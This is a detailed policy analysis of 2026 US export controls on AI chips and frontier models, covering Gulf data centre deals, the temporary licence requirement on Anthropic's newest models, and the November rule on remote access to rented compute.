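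For most of 2026 the United States approved more chip sales to China than China would allow in. In January Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they would allow H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research, but according to other reports they encouraged large companies to prepare orders. By late February Nvidia had a US licence for a small number of chips but no revenue from them, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said (*Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*, The Straits Times). In March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that both governments had given clearance and that production was restarting. By May the United States had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips, probably each, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any.

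Sales finally came in the autumn. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that this figure covers the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200, and that Nvidia gave no separate figure for that chip. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason.

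Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland in bulk. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* gives both figures, which come from unnamed sources. They are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At about $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for about 90,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost around $16 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the reported number is too high.

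If the number is right, ChinaTalk estimates that those chips would provide more computing power than all the AI chips China had legally bought from foreign companies by the end of 2025. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so the chips had already cleared American controls. China's import policy was holding them back to make Chinese companies buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

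### The Abu Dhabi campus: planned, licensed and built

During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus near Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 is building the first part, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

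A current Nvidia server needs roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including networking and cooling, so one gigawatt would supply about 500,000 chips. The UAE may import that many each year under an understanding with Washington, according to i24NEWS's *واشنطن تزود الإمارات بأحدث رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Reuters reported in 2025 that a fifth of these would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed the UAE about 50,000 H100s over three years under ordinary licences, though authorised companies could have brought in many more.

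The first licence for G42 was much smaller. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the company, enough to fill about a third of a 200-megawatt data centre. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said on 8 May 2026 that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived, but he did not say how many.

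| Stage | Capacity | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | Planned |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | Under construction since 2025 |
| First two buildings | 200 megawatts | Enclosed, with equipment going in, by August 2026 |
| Capacity confirmed in use | None | Late October 2026 |

The account of the buildings' progress comes from an interview with an executive of Khazna, the company constructing them, in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Khazna still expected to hand over the first capacity before the end of the year. Officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) put the first phase at 500 megawatts, but 200 is more believable because the two buildings are 100 megawatts each. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*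 (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as expected and everything after Stargate UAE as only planned.

Electricity is also a constraint, even though the UAE has plenty of gas and sunshine. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centres took about 3. Running all year, the full 5-gigawatt campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours, a quarter of the country's 2025 consumption. Emirati companies are building a solar and battery project that should provide 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a gas-fired plant of the same size for data centres. Together these would meet two-fifths of the campus's demand.

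### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has made a similar bargain through Humain, an AI company that its sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. Humain and Nvidia announced data centres of up to 500 megawatts over five years, with several hundred thousand chips, starting with 18,000. In November 2025 Humain and Elon Musk's xAI announced another 500 megawatts. That month the Commerce Department approved a licence for Humain covering up to 35,000 GB300s, the same limit as G42's.

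The department said both approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements. It did not publish the detailed terms, so outsiders cannot tell which customers Humain must turn away or who may inspect its buildings. Saudi Arabia has not received the treatment the UAE won in July 2026, and Saudi companies still need licences.

### What the Emirates gave, and what they received

The UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Al Otaiba puts Emirati commitments to the American economy at $1.4 trillion over ten years, more than twice what the UAE produces in a year. Such totals often include projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

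In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries that enjoy easier access to sensitive American goods. It kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted a list of approved buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

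Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. G42 and Core42 must apply again if they do not "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. BIS does not explain what that would involve, and it could mean anything from moving a head office to selling a controlling stake.

The rule does not limit how many chips approved buyers may import or set security standards for their data centres, though American controls on weapons-related and military uses still apply. Emirati officials refer to a "Regulated Technology Environment" under joint American and Emirati oversight, but describe its safeguards only in general terms. The published conditions for a data centre in Shanghai are therefore more detailed than those for one in Abu Dhabi, even though Abu Dhabi may receive far more powerful chips. The United States trusts the UAE more than China and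 may have attached strict terms in private, but nobody outside the American and Emirati governments can check whether the safeguards match those that the United States once published for a single supercomputer.

BIS gave mostly diplomatic reasons for the change. It cited Emirati help against Iran, more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, the UAE's role as a trading partner and improvements in the country's export controls. BIS has an officer in the UAE to watch for diversion.

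### The American AI Exports Program

The administration also wants to sell to countries that have not negotiated their own deals. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes exporting American chips, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". An executive order that month required the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program for this purpose.

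Under the order, companies form a consortium and propose a package that must include chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming. The consortium names the countries it wants to sell to and says who would build, own and operate the data centres. If the Commerce Department selects the package, the companies get priority for federal loans, loan guarantees, investment and other help. They still have to obtain any export licences they need.

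A health ministry choosing between an American package and a Chinese one may care more about the loan than the chips, so public finance could win customers that better hardware alone would not. But the arrangement gives the Commerce Department the conflicting jobs of promoting the package and deciding, through BIS, whether its chips are safe to export. In the 1970s, the agency that sent out warnings about exporters' pesticides did not also promote those products.

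### Can the United States keep control of chips in another country?

Supporters of these sales argue that Gulf governments will build data centres with or without American chips, and that the United States is better off if the chips are American. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American hardware will find it expensive to switch and will need new chips every few years, which gives Washington a lasting hold over it. G42's deadline of April 2027 also gives Washington leverage, because the company has a strong reason to behave well until then.

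The United States has this leverage over future deliveries, but much less over chips that have already arrived. At a realistic 40 percent of peak speed, 35,000 GB300s could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks. If a host government seized them, or quietly lent them to a Chinese laboratory, the government or the laboratory could train a very large model before an American refusal to sell more chips had much effect. A seized data centre would keep working at first, though it would lose the manufacturer's support and eventually run short of spare parts.

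Stealing model weights would be quicker still. Al Otaiba has said the Abu Dhabi campus could serve about half the world's population. To do that at high speed, American companies would have to keep copies of their models there, in buildings constructed by a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. An intelligence service with access to the buildings and their staff would have many ways to try to copy the models. The developers can encrypt the files and restrict who handles them, but they would be relying on those measures to hold against the state that guards the site.

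This does not mean that the Emirati government plans a breach. It has far more to lose from one than a front company, and it has tied much of its economic plan to American approval. But the data centres will last for decades, longer than any government or friendship can be relied on. The United States also wants things from the UAE, including investment and military bases, and might hesitate to punish a breach for fear of losing them.

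The danger of military attack received less attention in 2025, but in March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Reuters's sources said that by September the Emirati authorities were planning to spread the later phases across several sites, put some of them underground and add air defences. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the campus would make it harder to destroy but worse for training, which works best when the chips are close together. Each site would also need its own power connection, cooling and guards.

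### The host states' side

For the UAE, hosting data centres is a way to earn income after oil. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, argues in Gulf News' *Pioneering AI* that what matters now is who can build AI, power it and supply it to others. Al Otaiba told an American audience in May that the UAE had chosen American technology and was "not hedging", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The two aims are in tension, because a country that depends on a foreign agency's list for its chips controls its AI industry only as long as it stays on the list.

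Malaysia had attracted many data centres without a special agreement, and then came under suspicion as a route for chips to reach China. In July 2025 its trade ministry began to require a permit for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment. The ministry said it wanted to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to its list of controlled goods, and that it would not let traders use Malaysia to evade other countries' rules. Malaysia also had an interest in avoiding American restrictions. Bloomberg had reported, ten days before the permit requirement began, that the US government was drafting limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and policing its own ports gave Malaysia a better case against them.

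Despite the permit, BIS tightened its licensing for Malaysia and other countries in November 2026. The permit covers only chips that leave the country, not servers that a Malaysian company rents to foreign customers.

The disclosure rule that Malaysia announced that month could help with both problems, because it requires data centres to report both their chip imports and their power use. Chips in use draw a predictable amount of electricity. If a company has imported 50,000 H100s but its meters show enough power for only 10,000, the rest are either idle or somewhere else, and an inspector could then visit to check. Electricity bills don't show who is using the chips, but they are much harder to forge than a customer's declaration, and the host state can check them without asking US officials.

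## A model treated as an export: the Anthropic letter of June 2026

Until June 2026 the United States enforced export controls on AI chips but not on frontier models. The Diffusion Rule included a control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, but BIS had never enforced it, and it would still have let foreign customers use American models over a network. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described this as the first export control to target specific AI models. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide, and most customers could not use Fable 5 again until July.

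### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on how the government should examine frontier models before release. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the original text would hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final order cut the time officials had to review a new model from 90 days to 30. Developers could choose whether to submit a model.

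The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that they also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". In the order, Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or permits for developing or distributing AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The order therefore used only one of the four basic instruments, notification, which was voluntary for developers.

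The June letter did not formally contradict the order, because the Commerce Department relied on export law instead. But the letter did impose a licence requirement, and it arrived only ten days into the 60-day period the agencies had to set up the classified tests.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests related to hacking, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5's safeguards were important for preventing public misuse of the same abilities.

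Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass some of them. According to Reddie, the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's, in which the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that officials already knew about.

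The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to send either model anywhere abroad or to give any "foreign person" access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the wording from a copy Bloomberg obtained. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening and left its older ones running.

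After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of trusted partners. The letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* cites a Reuters report that the list had more than 100 companies and institutions. Fable 5 stayed under export controls until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

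Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had restored access for a set of American organisations. Although the licence requirement had gone, the company was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad.

### Why Americans lost access too

The letter included deemed exports, so it covered a Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as a customer in Toronto. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign, but read literally, the letter also covered an American using the models from Toronto, because it required a licence for any destination abroad.

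To keep serving Americans at home, Anthropic would have had to know every user's location and nationality. An IP address suggests a user's location but not their nationality, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. According to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, the company did not collect this information.

Many users also reached the models indirectly. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, warned on Mondaq that companies had built Claude into sales platforms and programming tools, some of which switched automatically to the newest version. A foreign contractor could be using the model through an American company that was Anthropic's customer.

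Reddie suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did put more pressure on the government than cutting off only foreigners would have. But with 90 minutes' notice and the threat of prosecution, Anthropic had few safe alternatives. It could not have checked hundreds of millions of users in one evening, though a company can check the staff of a hundred named organisations, as the exemption of 26 June required.

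The foreign employees included people Anthropic might need to repair the safeguards, as Rozenshtein warned. The Diffusion Rule had avoided this problem by exempting permanent employees of American and allied companies. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad, and concludes that such a ban locks out most of the engineers. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

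### The legal basis

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately, without a published rule or a comment period. BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick warned of this risk in the letter but gave no evidence for it. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern a factual basis, but says nobody had previously used the provision to require licences for every foreign person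 worldwide.

A risk from Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a hospital in Denmark. A spy can open an account anywhere under a false name, and the government could cite this in defence of the requirement. But a spy could also pose as an American, and export law gives BIS no power to make ordinary American users apply for licences.

The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The same section also requires consultation among agencies and public notice before the government identifies such a technology. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department whether it had met these requirements (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier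 Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked for the technical evidence and whether the department had tested competing models by the same standard.

### Is using a model an export?

Even if both provisions applied, BIS could require a licence only for an export, re-export or in-country transfer. Whether Anthropic exported anything depends on what the government was trying to control. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

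| What the government might control | Who would need a licence to receive it | How well export law fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights | Mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, because customers never receive the file | Well, because the weights are technology that someone can hand over |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive information needed for a controlled item | Arguably, if the government can say which items |
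| Any use of the model | Every foreign user, whatever they ask | Poorly, because BIS had long treated remote use as a service |

The letter named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone make or use. In practice it covered every use of the models. But BIS had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found that the opinions were still on the agency's website after the letter.

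In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence of that than the agency's own advice, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the word "release", on which the deemed-export rule depends. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but does not see the model's weights or code.

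The government's best argument is that foreign laboratories could copy the models' abilities through distillation, as Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. Engineers can do this with considerable effort, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is legally persuasive. The worry about distillation is still reasonable, but copying a model takes an enormous number of queries, so limits on heavy users would address it more directly than requiring a licence for everyone.

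Another possible defence was the export rules' exemption for software that is already widely available to the public. To claim it, Anthropic would have had to say that the public had received its software, which would have been awkward to combine with its better argument about release, that customers had received only answers.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left less for a court to decide, but Legion could still argue that the case mattered because Lutnick claimed the right to reimpose them.

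### Was the danger serious enough?

Sacks described the bypass as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a product over such a narrow problem, nearly all new releases would stop. After further tests, it said several weaker models had matched everything in Amazon's report.

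Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But it also said that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had examined Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. CAISI belongs to the same department that sent the letter, and the department published no evidence to the contrary. The public evidence on the reported bypass therefore favours Anthropic. A later bypass could be worse, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats a model's safeguards much more broadly.

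Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted 126 signatures soon after the letter appeared, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories argued that the models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that the ban took a useful tool from defenders while attackers could use Chinese open-weight models that were only months behind.

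Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, replied that the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders could not use Mythos 5. In the British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July, the strongest American models did far better at the hardest attacks than the Chinese ones, which also complicates the signatories' case. Their argument is strongest for routine work such as checking a company's own code, where weaker models are often good enough for both attackers and defenders.

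### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports these terms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Lutnick wrote that he could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

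Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but stopped harmless programming requests more often. It promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, provide staff to help them, and set aside computing power for government research.

Anthropic had already been doing much of this for nearly two years. Early access was still voluntary under the executive order, but Anthropic now had to consider what might happen if it stopped cooperating. HSF Kramer reasonably asks how voluntary the review process really is. The promises resemble the conditions on an export licence, except that BIS had not published any rule setting out what a developer must do or when it has done enough.

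Anthropic did not object in principle to government power over releases. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model if independent assessors found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. There was reason to suspect political motives, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. Neither fact proves that officials acted out of hostility, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier to dispel.

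### Allies and customers

Companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski note that these customers' contracts gave them no remedy. The French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders were among those who called for Europe to develop its own AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, since few can afford to train frontier models themselves.

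The shutdown also undercut the administration's own American AI Exports Program. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that officials' willingness to withdraw the best American models so abruptly showed that they no longer cared about the strategy behind the program. A government buying a full American package of chips and models now had to consider that the models could stop working overnight, even though chips already delivered would keep running.

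Competitors quickly made use of the shutdown. The day after it, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available regardless of borders. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser present these releases as responses to American policy. The advertising probably was a response, but training of GLM-5.2 must have begun before the shutdown.

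Graylin and Rosenwasser also note that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent among its top models in 2026. That growth began long before the letter, and lower prices could explain much of it. The figures show that customers had alternatives, but not how many left because of the shutdown. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* calls foreign doubts about American reliability justified, even though the controls lasted less than three weeks.

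### What followed for other developers

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic, but OpenAI said it was acting on a government request. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step while it worked with officials on a process for future releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not ideal.

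Anthropic has kept its public and restricted models separate. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It later made Fable 5.2 generally available.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Commerce Department has sent a similar letter to anyone else, because such letters are confidential. The public learned of the first one because Anthropic announced it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use a temporary category on its control list, ECCN 0Y521, to publish the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know before a release whether they needed a licence. BIS published a rule on remote access in November 2026, but it applies to rented chips.

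## Controls on rented computing power: the US rule of November 2026

Suppose a Chinese AI company wanted to use 1,000 H100s in Malaysia in 2025. If its Malaysian subsidiary bought the chips, the seller needed a US licence, because the November 2023 requirement covered chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. If a Malaysian company bought the chips and rented them all to the Chinese company, apparently nobody needed a licence, because the chips belonged to a Malaysian firm and BIS had long treated rented computing capacity as a service outside its rules.

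Chip sales shifted accordingly. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, far higher than their economies would suggest. For a while, exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still covered even direct sales to Chinese subsidiaries. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to another section of the regulations, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). In May 2026, BIS told companies that the requirement still applied.

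Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to cloud access. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by November. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, senators have also proposed letting Congress review licences for AI chip sales to China, having the Commerce Department track exported chips, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on supplying Chinese chipmakers.

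WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass Lawler's bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra legal authority. In November 2026, BIS acted without the bill, issuing *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The rule has applied since 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

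The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but did not write it. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau credited the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies diverting chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, said this controversy drove the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The controversy may explain the timing, but the House had voted to control remote access ten months earlier.

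### A licence that depends on who rents the chips

The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. The requirement also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology. BIS reviews applications case by case and allows none of the usual licence exceptions.

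A customer who rents computing power receives no goods, so BIS regulates what the data centre does with its chips. If an operator in Thailand buys a large cluster and starts renting it to a Chinese company a year later, BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips have not moved. The operator then needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original import. WilmerHale found no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

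Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States, as National Law Review points out, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the new control. American officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia, but this is still a large omission from a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from using AI compute, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. A law on remote access, such as Lawler's bill, could cover data centres both in the United States and abroad.

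### What 12 million TPP can do

National Law Review worked out how much hardware it takes to exceed the limit:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would perform:

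758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

At that rate, a developer would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. To finish in three months, the developer would need about 32,000 H100s, more than forty times the limit.

The limit looks far lower than necessary for BIS's stated aim of hindering Chinese companies from training advanced models, but a low limit makes evasion harder. If BIS had set it at 10,000 H100s, a company could have assembled a frontier-sized cluster by renting from four operators. Under the actual limit, it would need more than forty, and would have to connect all their clusters to train a single model. BIS also adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if their only connection is digital.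 A customer could still try to link clusters from several unrelated operators without telling them, though slow connections would make training inefficient.

The limit also covers work that is far from the frontier. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, which come to roughly 32 million TPP, so a Chinese company can now rent such a cluster abroad only if its supplier gets a licence. The same training would take more than two and a half times as long on a cluster below the limit. The limit applies equally to chips used for experiments and for serving customers.

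The rule does less to prevent some of the other dangers BIS mentions, such as cyber-espionage. In three months, 757 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than enough to adapt an existing open-weight model to write cyberattacks.

The new threshold counts only the computing power that companies from embargoed countries can use, so a Malaysian data centre with no such customers can't exceed it, whatever its size. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" because the Diffusion Rule let a company import more than twice as much each year without a licence. But that allowance covered purchases by companies outside the embargoed countries, so the two figures measure different things.

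It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. WilmerHale describes it as covering all such companies' combined access at one data centre or group of linked ones, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track each customer group's share. If BIS counts each customer separately, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of twenty unrelated Chinese start-ups without a licence.

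The rule's effect will depend largely on how BIS handles applications, because the threshold triggers a review and does not cap what a company may rent. BIS has not said what it will consider. It could approve a cluster of 5,000 chips for a Chinese airline's booking system, or it could refuse nearly every application.

### Checking the customer's customers

Before shipping chips, a seller has to find out who will use the data centre. BIS expects the seller to obtain the operator's checks on its customers, including whether any person or company in Macau or a Country Group D:5 destination directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. If the operator will not or cannot provide enough information, the seller is legally presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt first.

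This presumption removes an advantage that providers used to gain by not asking customers questions. It does not help much against false answers, because a front company can fill in a customer form as easily as an honest company can. The rule also doesn't settle how much ownership matters. Whether a licence is required depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the wording on customer checks may extend the idea of a parent to anyone with control. A Singaporean start-up with a powerful Chinese investor may or may not be covered.

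BIS also counts computing power that a non-Chinese company uses to train, help train or provide models for a Chinese company. Read literally, this could cover a Japanese software firm that rents 1,000 H100s and sells a translation model to a bank in Shanghai. Both the data centre and the company that sold it the chips would have to know who the software firm's customers are.

Exporters can't avoid the control by assembling servers abroad. They can usually ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign-made product, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that they can't for these chips if anyone in the supply chain knows of a forbidden use.

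### The deadline for existing services

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale could not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. If an operator bought its chips in 2024 and has changed nothing since, it is hard to say what export or transfer has taken place.

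The threat may still deter operators who plan to buy more chips, but it matters less to those who expect to leave the business or already have enough chips to finish a customer's training run. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) also points out that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but receives no licence before the deadline.

In the rule's introduction, BIS also argued that some of these rentals had needed a licence since 2023, because chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company buys them or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It urged companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. In BIS's view, a seller that supplied chips to a Malaysian data centre in 2024, knowing that a Chinese company would use 60 percent of its computing power, may therefore have broken the law.

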